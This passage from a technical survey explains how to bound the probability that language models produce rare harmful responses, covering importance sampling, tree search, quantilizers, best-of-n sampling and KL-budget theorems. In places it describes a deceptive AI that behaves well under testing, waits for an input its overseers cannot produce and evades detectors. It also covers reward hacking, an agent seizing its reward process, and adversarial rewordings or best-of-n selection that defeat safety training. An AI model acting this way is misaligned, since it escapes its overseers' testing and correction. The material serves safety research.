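The saving is far smaller than in the example with two responses because real harmful responses are numerous and varied, and no altered model reproduces their proportions well. The comparison also leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response. It therefore supports the method for risks down to about 10⁻⁴. Some of the reported estimates are much lower, including one of 5×10⁻¹² for Phi-4, and plain sampling cannot check those. (Researchers also reweight data from a safe policy in a similar way to choose how far a new policy may move from it.)

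### Why an estimate is not an upper limit

Suppose the model in the example also produces a third harmful response, C, with probability 10⁻³, while g produces it with probability 10⁻⁵. The true risk is then 1.1×10⁻³. A thousand draws from g miss C about 99% of the time, and the estimate comes out near 10⁻⁴, about one eleventh of the true risk. In the other 1% of cases, C usually appears once, with a weight of 100, and raises the estimate to about 0.1. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every run underestimates the risk. Nothing in such a run reveals the error, because the observed weights are all small and similar.

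A cap on the weights would give a true upper limit on q. If ρ(y)/g(y) never exceeds W, then q is at most W times the risk of g, by the argument for ratio caps. After k harmless draws from g, q is at most about 3W/k. But W cannot be below 1, because each policy's probabilities add up to one, so this limit is never better than the 3/k from plain sampling. Importance sampling saves samples when its users guess correctly where the harmful responses are, but a guarantee that covers unforeseen harms cannot depend on that guess.

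Errors by the judge affect every method that uses a judge. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 10⁻⁵, a true risk of 10⁻⁹ looks like 10⁻⁵ however many samples one draws. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, the estimate is half of what it should be. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge does not recognise. A Clopper–Pearson interval has the same weakness, because it covers the rate at which the judge flags responses, which may differ from the rate of harm.

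### Searching the tree of responses

Sampling ignores useful information, because a model computes the probability of every possible next token, which gives the probability of any full or partial response. The possible responses form a tree that starts from the empty response and branches at each token. Adding up the probabilities of different harmful responses gives a lower limit on q that doesn't depend on a statistical confidence level.

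Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search this tree for harm. They assume that once a partial response is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too, so they can count the probability of the whole branch at once. Their algorithm gives each partial response a score that combines its probability with a measure of how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful responses. It then repeats these steps:

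1. Take the partial response with the highest score.
2. Extend it with each of its most likely next tokens, usually 10 or 20 of them.
3. Add the probability of any extension that is now harmful to the lower limit, and stop exploring that branch.
4. Return the other extensions to the list.

After using half of its computing budget, the algorithm switches to completing the most promising partial responses with their most likely tokens. A poor score makes the search less productive, but the lower limit stays valid because it includes only harm the search has found.

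With a budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling produced no harmful responses in any experiment. On one prompt for Phi-4, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of harm was 0.264, which is what about a dozen responses would give if none were harmful. The tree search gave a lower limit of 2.3×10⁻¹⁴ at a temperature of 1. For a request to Llama-3.2-3B about robbing a bank, the lower limits ranged from about 6×10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3×10⁻⁶ across temperatures, and the upper limits from sampling were around 0.1.

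The search also found an unlikely opening token after which the model responded harmfully, which ordinary sampling would almost never have shown. Such a discovery can prove that a model is less safe than its developer requires, and it supplies examples for further training. But the true risk on the Phi-4 prompt could still lie anywhere in a range spanning 13 orders of magnitude, and the tree search does not lower the upper end of that range.

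Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, obtain both limits by also counting the harmless responses. Their algorithm begins with all of the probability unresolved. At each step, it takes the most probable unresolved sequence. If the sequence is a complete response, the judge classifies it. If it is incomplete, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its possible next tokens, and the extended sequences join the unresolved ones. If the algorithm has classified 0.62 of the probability as harmless and 0.03 as harmful, with 0.35 unresolved, then the risk is between 0.03 and 0.38. (BEAVER reports limits on the probability of passing the check, so one subtracts them from 1 to get limits on the risk.)

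These limits are valid no matter when the search stops, provided the judge always gives the same verdict on the same response. The Beaver website describes an earlier version that, like Nazeri and colleagues' method, required a response to stay harmful once it became harmful. The revised algorithm can evaluate complete responses instead, so it also works where a later sentence could make an earlier one harmless.

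Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable sequence first resolves every sequence with a probability above a chosen tolerance using the least computation. Any method must extend all the incomplete sequences above the tolerance. Because a sequence can never become more probable as it gets longer, taking sequences in order of probability extends exactly those sequences.

The tolerance applies to each sequence separately, so many improbable sequences can add up to a large unresolved probability. On a test of insecure code with Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the two limits was 0.393 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.247 at 0.001, and 0.153 at 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took more than five times as many runs of the model. If these trends continued, narrowing the gap to 10⁻⁹ would take about 39 more tenfold reductions and more than 10²⁷ times as many runs.

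Much of the difficulty comes from response length. With a branching factor of 1.2, a typical 32-token response has a probability of about 0.003, which the algorithm can resolve at a tolerance of 0.001. A typical 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, far below that tolerance.

Wadhwa and colleagues therefore tested responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each task. They put adversarial instructions before the requests. They called a prompt risky if the algorithm proved that its risk exceeded 10%, and safe if the algorithm proved that its risk was at most 10%.

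The limits were tightest on a privacy task, in which the model could reveal email addresses from a leaked collection. For Qwen3-4B, the average risk was between 48.3% and 48.7%, after about 16 runs of the model per prompt. On toxic language, its average risk was between 9% and 32%, with 54 prompts risky, 142 safe and 104 undecided. Llama-3.3-70B had 279 risky prompts on that task, but a sampling method with the same maximum budget could prove only 34 of them risky. That method also gives valid limits, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, but it keeps drawing the same likely responses.

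Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' search, using 50 prompts from each of two tasks. BEAVER proved that more prompts were risky for both models. On toxic language, for example, it proved this for 47 prompts with Gemma-3-12B, while the search did so for 20. The 10% threshold favours BEAVER because reaching it depends on finding the most probable harmful responses, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find very improbable ones.

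None of these results comes close to certifying a risk of 10⁻⁹. To save memory, BEAVER discards the least likely tokens at each step and counts their probability as unresolved. On the code and toxicity tasks, this alone left about 2% of the probability unresolved on average.

### From one prompt to many

A value of q applies to one exact prompt, and small changes of wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was 1.3×10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful rewording, about two million times higher. On another request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated risk rose from exactly zero to 0.14 with one rewording. These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so the typical change is smaller, but deployed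 models receive far more than 25 versions of common requests.

The risk across a population of prompts is the average of q over that population. If one prompt in a thousand has a risk of 0.28 and the others have none, the average is 2.8×10⁻⁴, although no prompt has that risk. The average predicts how many harmful responses a service will produce in total. The highest risk among the prompts is more useful for judging whether someone can reliably obtain a harmful response.

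Jones and colleagues forecast the highest risk of any prompt in deployment from a much smaller test. They convert each prompt's risk q to −ln(−ln q), then fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest value among many more prompts. With tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test, but people looking for weaknesses will look for prompts that differ from them.

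Wadhwa and colleagues combine their limits for single prompts with a Clopper–Pearson interval over prompts. BEAVER proved Llama-3.3-70B risky on 279 of 300 randomly chosen toxicity prompts, so with 95% confidence, at least 89.5% of the prompts in that population are risky. The upper end of the interval, 95.6%, limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky. The total share of risky prompts could be higher, because undecided prompts may be risky too.

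Other research treats the prompt as the only source of randomness. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low-probability estimation as finding the probability that a random input leads a model to a given kind of output. Wu and Hilton studied small models of one to four layers that always chose the most likely next token. They estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token the most likely one, for tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. They calculated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs, for which a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would be chosen only about four times.

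Importance sampling over inputs gave the best results, but Wu and Hilton still wanted methods that do not have to find an input that produces the output in question, because for some models finding one is practically impossible. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit string, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of the string's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

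Their main alternative splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n inputs into n² artificial combinations, which is enough to estimate much lower probabilities. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the two approaches fail differently on the same models. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned zero. Recombining internal activity avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, just as a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be broken into eight successive one-in-ten chances. It was less biased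 overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which method did better depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized roughly equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. Under the score that Wu and Hilton had used, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, and the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. The second score is the appropriate one for a relative bound, since an estimate of q that is ten times too low makes the bound from a ratio cap ten times too low as well. However, a method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate a particular q.

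The Center's most recent work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), uses no samples. Its method calculates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a simple neural network. For wide networks with random weights, this was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. The method has not yet been shown to work on trained language models, which have structure that random networks lack.

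### The complexity of catastrophic acts

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a reason to expect, even without measurement, that some harms are extremely rare. Catastrophic actions, such as designing a doomsday device, are so complex that an AI system cannot produce one by chance. In a simplified illustration, an action is catastrophic only if it has all of 20 independent features, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The probability that all 20 occur together is then 10⁻⁴⁰.

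The Center's main concern is a system that intends harm but behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act. If it did so once in a trillion tests, red-teamers, who search for inputs that cause harm, would probably never see it, but its rate of catastrophic action would be 10²⁸ times the accidental rate in the illustration. An estimate could therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude and still distinguish this system from one that causes harm only by accident.

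The argument assumes independence, but a few opening tokens can determine the direction of a whole response. A model that has learned from accounts of people planning harm might therefore produce a detailed plan about as often as it produces the opening of one. The argument also doesn't cover simple harms. The responses that Angell and colleagues counted required no elaborate plan, and for most requests, some models produced them within 10,000 attempts.

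The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic action. Wu and Hilton note that the definition would have to be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident. The Center suggests that a weaker, trusted AI system could examine each action, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger system. If harmless actions set off this detector more often than a deceptive system makes mistakes, the false alarms would hide those mistakes. If the deceptive system knows of a catastrophic action that the detector can never recognise, it can take that action and still appear harmless.

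Even a perfect detector would catch harm only on the inputs that its operators try. A deceptive system could delay catastrophic action until it receives an input that they cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone will probably solve later. Its measured rate of such action could be zero until then.

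## Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

In "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to build a useful policy that obeys a ratio cap. Her starting point was the maximizer, a system that always takes the action with the highest estimated utility. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best of the actions that the reference policy might take. Developers already use a closely related method, best-of-n sampling, with language models.

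### Drawing from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs a reference policy ρ, an estimate of each action's utility, and a fraction f between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Rank the actions from highest to lowest estimated utility.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under ρ, until the total reaches f.
3. Draw one of these actions, giving each the probability ρ(y)/f.

If including all of the last action's reference probability would take the total past f, the quantilizer counts only enough of it to reach f. Suppose four actions, from best to worst, have reference probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, and f is 0.1. The best action contributes 0.05 and the next contributes the remaining 0.05, so the quantilizer takes each of them half the time. Their likelihood ratios relative to the reference policy are 10 and about 3.3.

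The quantilizer assigns each action y a probability of at most ρ(y)/f, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/f. Its risk is therefore at most q/f, and the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most 1/f times its expected value under the reference policy. The factor 1/f is 10 when f = 0.1 and 100 when f = 0.01.

The fraction refers to probability under ρ, not the number of actions. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* worried that a very capable system could fill the top of the ranking by listing thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action. These variants make no difference if the reference policy rarely takes any of them. MIRI answers another objection in the same way. A system that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer to do its work, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the reference policy almost never would.

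### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no policy offers a better tradeoff than a quantilizer between estimated utility and a guaranteed bound on expected cost. The theorem assumes that the cost function is unknown, except that it is never negative and its expected value under the reference policy is at most L.

Let a be the action with the largest likelihood ratio, M = π(a)/ρ(a), between a policy π and the reference policy ρ. If a costs L/ρ(a) and every other action costs nothing, the expected cost is L under ρ and π(a)·L/ρ(a) = M·L under π. No action has a ratio above M, so if the expected cost under ρ is at most L, the worst-case expected cost under π is exactly M·L. Keeping it to L/f therefore requires a likelihood ratio of at most 1/f on every action. The quantilizer gets the most estimated utility under that limit by giving the best action as much probability as the limit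 allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one.

The proof also shows why a quantilizer keeps the best-scoring actions, although these may seem the most suspicious. If the cost could lie anywhere, dropping them lowers utility without improving the guarantee. According to a reply to the question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, removing the top can be optimal under a different assumption, in which the utility estimate gets worse faster. In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor describes a quantilizer as the best response to a utility estimate that is accurate on average over the reference policy's actions but may be badly wrong on rare ones.

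The theorem depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended it to actions with hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. Suppose half of the reference policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with f = 0.5 might select only the harmful half. Carey proves that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee, and that if hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee. The q/f bound on the probability of harm still holds when actions have hidden benefits, because it counts harmful responses without subtracting benefits.

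The theorem does not fix f. As Carey explains in *When to use quantilization*, a smaller f raises the expected score but also raises the possible hidden cost, L/f. If scores under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction f has an average score of 1 − f/2, and the guaranteed result is 1 − f/2 − L/f. With L = 0.01, the best choice is f = 0.14, which guarantees 0.86, while imitation guarantees 0.49. With L at 0.5 or above, imitation is best. (Developers with suitable data can also choose the cap from measured rates of harm.)

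### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses a language model and a scoring function, usually a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate a response. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The returned response can be harmful only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, so

p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ nq.

The same argument applies to any single response, so best-of-n sampling makes each response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The argument doesn't depend on the scores, so this cap holds even if an attacker has trained the reward model to score harmful responses higher.

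*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-n responses. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, and the likelihood ratio for an improbable response is about n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, this ratio is about 10 for the highest-scoring responses, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and zero below it. The best-of-10 ratio changes more smoothly with score, and about 65% of best-of-10 responses come from the top tenth.

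Commenters on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggest another approximation, which draws N responses and returns a random one from the m that score highest. Its ratio cap is N/m, because a response y appears Nρ(y) times on average among the draws, and the method picks each appearance with probability at most 1/m. Drawing 1,000 responses and choosing from the top 100 therefore gives a cap of 10.

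A developer can also keep drawing responses until one reaches a threshold score. If a fraction f of the reference policy's responses reach it, Beirami and colleagues show that this method takes 1/f draws on average and has a KL divergence of ln(1/f) from the reference policy. The method is a quantilizer, but its cap of 1/f depends on the prompt. If only one response in a million reaches the threshold, the cap is a million.

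Whether best-of-n or the quantilizer is better depends on how closeness to the reference policy is measured. Beirami and colleagues compare them by win rate, the probability that the new policy's response outscores one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. At a ratio cap of 10, the quantilizer wins 95% of the time and best-of-10 at most 91%. If the quantilizer is instead matched to best-of-10's KL divergence, about 1.4 nats, it wins 88% of the time. Beirami and colleagues favour best-of-n because they use KL divergence to measure how well a model keeps its existing abilities. For limiting rare harms, the ratio cap is the better measure, and the quantilizer's cap at 1.4 nats is about 4, compared with 10 for best-of-10.

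### The same policy under different bounds

Researchers commonly give the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states that this is exact when no single outcome has positive probability. Language model responses do have positive probabilities, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound in that case, assuming finitely many possible responses and no tied scores. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

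When a model has few likely responses, the error can be large. For a model that gives two responses equal probability, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and more for larger n.

With n = 1,000 and q = 10⁻⁹, the direct argument limits the risk to 10⁻⁶. The KL formula gives 5.9 nats, and a policy known only to have a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats could have a risk of about 0.32. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also bounds the Rényi divergences of best-of-n. At order 2 the bound is ln(n²/(2n − 1)), or 6.2 nats, which limits the risk to 7×10⁻⁴. At a million such prompts a day, the direct limit allows about one harmful response, the Rényi limit about 700 and the KL limit about 315,000. The true rate is at most one a day, because best-of-1,000 cannot make any response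 more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

This difference matters when comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. With q = 10⁻⁹, the risk from best-of-n would be at most 6×10⁻⁵, whereas the upper bound for the reinforcement-learned policy, based on divergence alone, would be 0.52.

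### Repeated choices

A quantilizer that takes T actions has a ratio cap of (1/f)ᵀ over the whole sequence. With f = 0.1 and nine actions, the cap is a billion, so a reference risk of 10⁻⁹ gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. Best-of-n likewise has a cap of nᵀ when applied T times. Beirami and colleagues discuss a version that selects a response block by block and generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. But choosing the best of 10 candidates for each of ten blocks gives a cap of 10¹⁰, compared with 10 for choosing among ten complete responses.

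The bound on expected harm does not compound in this way if each action causes its own harm, independently of the others. The expected total harm is then at most 1/f times the reference policy's, however many actions there are. The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of actions. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share each minute, with a reference policy that chooses either option with equal probability. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A policy whose choices encode one particular harmful program has a likelihood ratio of only 2 at each step, but 2 to the power of a million for the whole sequence.

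Ranking whole plans avoids the compounding. Suppose a player names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, and the reference policy picks both uniformly at random. The top eighth of pairs are those whose sum is at least 1.5. Choosing from the top eighth separately for each number gives pairs in which both are at least 0.875, which are only 1/64 of all pairs. If all the harm lies in those pairs, choosing the numbers separately makes harm 64 times as likely as under the reference policy, while choosing among whole pairs makes it 8 times as likely. The average score is 1.88 with separate choices and 1.67 with whole pairs. Keeping the total cap at 8 with separate choices would require f = 0.35 for each number, which would lower the average score to 1.65.

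A language model can write several complete responses before anyone sees them, which makes it easy to select among whole responses. An agent working in the world must predict where each plan would lead, and often has to change course. The choice of reference policy also matters for such an agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) points out that if one faulty state gives a high reward and many routes lead to it, most high-scoring plans may exploit the same fault. Picking one of those plans at random then offers little protection.

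### Common harms and rare successes

A ratio cap allows the risk to be a multiple of the reference policy's. If q is 10⁻³, best-of-1,000 can respond harmfully up to 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request from Llama-3.1-8B and found a harmful response for 74% of requests. A scoring function that preferred harmful responses would have selected one for each of those requests. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers can use best-of-n in this way to defeat a model's safety training.

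The cap also limits usefulness. If a good response has probability g under the reference policy, a quantilizer produces one with probability at most g/f. To succeed half the time, it needs f to be at most 2g, so the limit on its risk can be no lower than q/(2g). With q = 10⁻⁹, this limit is 5×10⁻⁸ if one response in a hundred is good, and 5×10⁻⁴ if one in a million is. In the second case, finding a response would also take about 500,000 draws on average. If good responses are as rare as harmful ones, the limit is 0.5. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that the reference policy sometimes does well, and offer little for tasks that it can almost never do.

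### Experiments with quantilizers

Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizer in a small grid world. The grid had one faulty tile, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9. Their quantilizer explored the grid, picked at random among the tiles whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stayed on the chosen tile. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, over 100 runs.

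| Goal tiles | Q-learning, average true reward | Quantilizer with a threshold of 0.2, average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 |

Q-learning settled on the faulty tile. On average, the quantilizer did about as well as choosing uniformly at random among the rewarding tiles, which would average 0.72 with four goal tiles and one faulty tile. Single runs varied widely because each usually ended on either a goal tile or the faulty one. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizer's average dropped to 0.049, even though the goal tile also passes that threshold.

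Everitt and colleagues also proved a bound for environments where an agent can stay in any state and high rewards are plentiful. If at most 0.1% of states are faulty and rewards range from 0 to 1, the quantilizer loses at most about 0.06 reward per step relative to the best policy. Their bound for more general environments is often much weaker, and they describe that version as unsuitable for practical use.

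Carey used human demonstrations as the reference policy in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score:

- driving a car out of a valley, scored by how far right the car was
- making a one-legged robot hop, scored by how far it leaned forward
- playing video pinball, where players could gain points by trapping the ball between two bumpers

The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. Reinforcement learning exploited the flawed score in all three tasks and did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat it each time. Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, because the hidden effect there could only be a penalty.

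The guarantee applies to sampling from the top fraction of the reference policy itself. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, and such a network is not guaranteed to stay within the ratio cap. In pinball, the top 1% of the 380 demonstrations is about four games.

### Best-of-n with a flawed reward model

Experiments with best-of-n show a similar problem in language models. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), three models answered school mathematics questions and a reward model chose among their answers. The reward model's score kept rising with n, but accuracy peaked and then fell, so the score alone could not show when to stop increasing n.

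A simple example reproduces this pattern. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 49% are wrong and score lower, and 1% are deceptive, meaning they are wrong but score highest of all. Best-of-n returns a correct answer when its n draws include at least one correct answer and no deceptive ones, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Accuracy rises from 50% at n = 1 to 93% at n = 6, then falls to 37% at n = 100, where 63% of the selected answers are deceptive, up from 1% at n = 1.

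Researchers have tried to reduce this effect by changing the reward model or the way responses are selected. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it, and proposes a more pessimistic way to select responses using a single reward model. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by win rate and propose a variant of best-of-n that provably removes reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors.

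These methods aim to improve the typical response. If a method still returns one of n draws from the reference policy, the upper bound of nq applies regardless of how well it scores them. Increasing n past the point where average quality peaks lowers that average and loosens the guarantee against rare harms.

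## A KL budget against a learned imitation of people

A base model used as the reference policy only imitates the people who wrote its training text, and it can give noticeable probability to things they would never do. Cohen and colleagues studied what happens when an optimiser exploits that difference.

The argument involves three policies. The trusted policy, τ, is the behaviour of the people. The imitation, ρ, is a model trained to predict that behaviour. The trained policy, π, starts from the imitation and learns to get a high reward. The developer wants π to stay close to τ, but can calculate only its divergence from ρ.

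### Why two small divergences are not enough

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, this rule means that if two towns are each within 10 km of a third, they are within 20 km of each other.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a single yes-or-no action. Suppose people never take the action, the imitation takes it with probability 0.005, and the trained policy copies the imitation exactly. Then KL(π‖ρ) is zero, and KL(τ‖ρ) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the trained policy sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes.

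Learning from human text makes KL(τ‖ρ) small, because training penalises a model for giving low probability to what people wrote. It penalises the model much less for giving probability to things they would never write. If people never respond harmfully and the imitation does so with probability q, the mismatch adds only about q nats to KL(τ‖ρ). Reducing q from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ therefore improves the imitation by only about 0.001 nats per response, so training only weakly favours this reduction. But with a ratio cap of e, the same reduction lowers the limit on the trained policy's risk from 0.3% to about three in a billion. With a KL budget of 1 nat, the trained policy's risk can reach 22% when q is 10⁻³, even though the people's own risk is zero.

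### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns how much KL divergence an optimiser needs to get nearly the highest possible score. They assume that the score is imperfect and that near-maximal scores are dangerous. For example, the only way for an agent to secure maximal reward permanently might be to seize control of the process that rewards it.

The imitation in the theorem is an ideal one called Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis about people's behaviour that a computer program can express, where each program gives probabilities for the next action after any history. The proof goes as follows:

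1. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. A program that is 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight.
2. After each human action, the imitation multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its own prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses, known as a Bayesian mixture.
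3. Take an event E that has never happened and is easy to describe. One of Cohen and colleagues' examples is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.
4. For every hypothesis H there is a modified hypothesis H′. It makes the same predictions as H until E happens, and afterwards it predicts that people will follow a policy with a near-maximal score.
5. The program for H′ is longer than the program for H by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the scoring rule, the event and the target score, plus a constant amount of code that searches for a policy reaching the target.
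6. Until E happens, H and H′ give the same probability to everything people do, so no amount of human data changes the ratio of their weights. H′ keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of H.
7. The weights of all the original hypotheses sum to one, so the weights of the modified ones sum to at least 2^(−Δ).

Once E happens, the imitation gives every sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The likelihood ratio between the near-optimal policy and the imitation is therefore never above 2^Δ, and the KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The published theorem states a looser bound of Δ/ln 2.)

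If Δ is 20, a budget of 13.9 nats is enough to follow the near-optimal policy with certainty. This amount doesn't depend on how long the policy runs after E happens or how carefully the people behaved before it. The agent can also copy the imitation until E happens, which uses none of the budget, so all of it is still available at that moment.

A ratio cap would limit the damage much better than a KL budget here, but neither would guarantee the people's risk of zero, because both limit risk relative to the imitation. With Δ = 20, the imitation may follow the dangerous policy about one time in a million. A ratio cap of e raises that to at most about three in a million, while a KL budget of 1 nat allows about 10%.

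The theorem is less alarming for small budgets than this example suggests. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant in Δ as small, roughly the code needed for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but they do not give a figure. If Δ were 800 bits, or 100 bytes of code, the theorem would guarantee an agent a near-optimal policy only if its budget were at least about 555 nats. A chatbot writing one short response would normally stay far below that. An agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token would reach 555 nats after about 55,000 tokens, so the theorem matters most for agents that run for a long time.

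### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of human data does not appear in the theorem, so although more data should make the imitation more accurate, it can make a larger budget safe only indirectly. More data gradually leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, so the simplest remaining ones take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in someone's second month of life with the simplest new event in their most recent month.

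They prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. The proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which is always new when it happens. Most large numbers take many bits to specify, but some, such as a 1 followed by a million zeros, have short descriptions. So however long the agent has been running, some later step has a short description.

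That step may be extremely far away, however. The proposition does not limit how long the agent has to wait, and a simple event that comes after the agent has stopped running is harmless. Whether new events are frequent enough to matter is an empirical question. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Total variation distance would do worse even with a perfect imitation, because an optimiser limited by it raises the probability only of the highest-scoring actions. If it had raised any other action, it could move a little of that probability to the best one, which would improve its score without increasing the distance. (Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is a more cautious imitation that asks for help when it is unsure.)

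### The experiment with Mixtral

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, and Mixtral generated the student's replies. A small language model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the teacher's reference policy.

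The researchers first tried the usual method of applying a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built the limit into the policy. At each token, the agent chooses how much of its remaining budget to use, and the software blends Mixtral's probabilities with the agent's preferred ones until the divergence matches that amount.

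They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to get nearly as much reward as the others.

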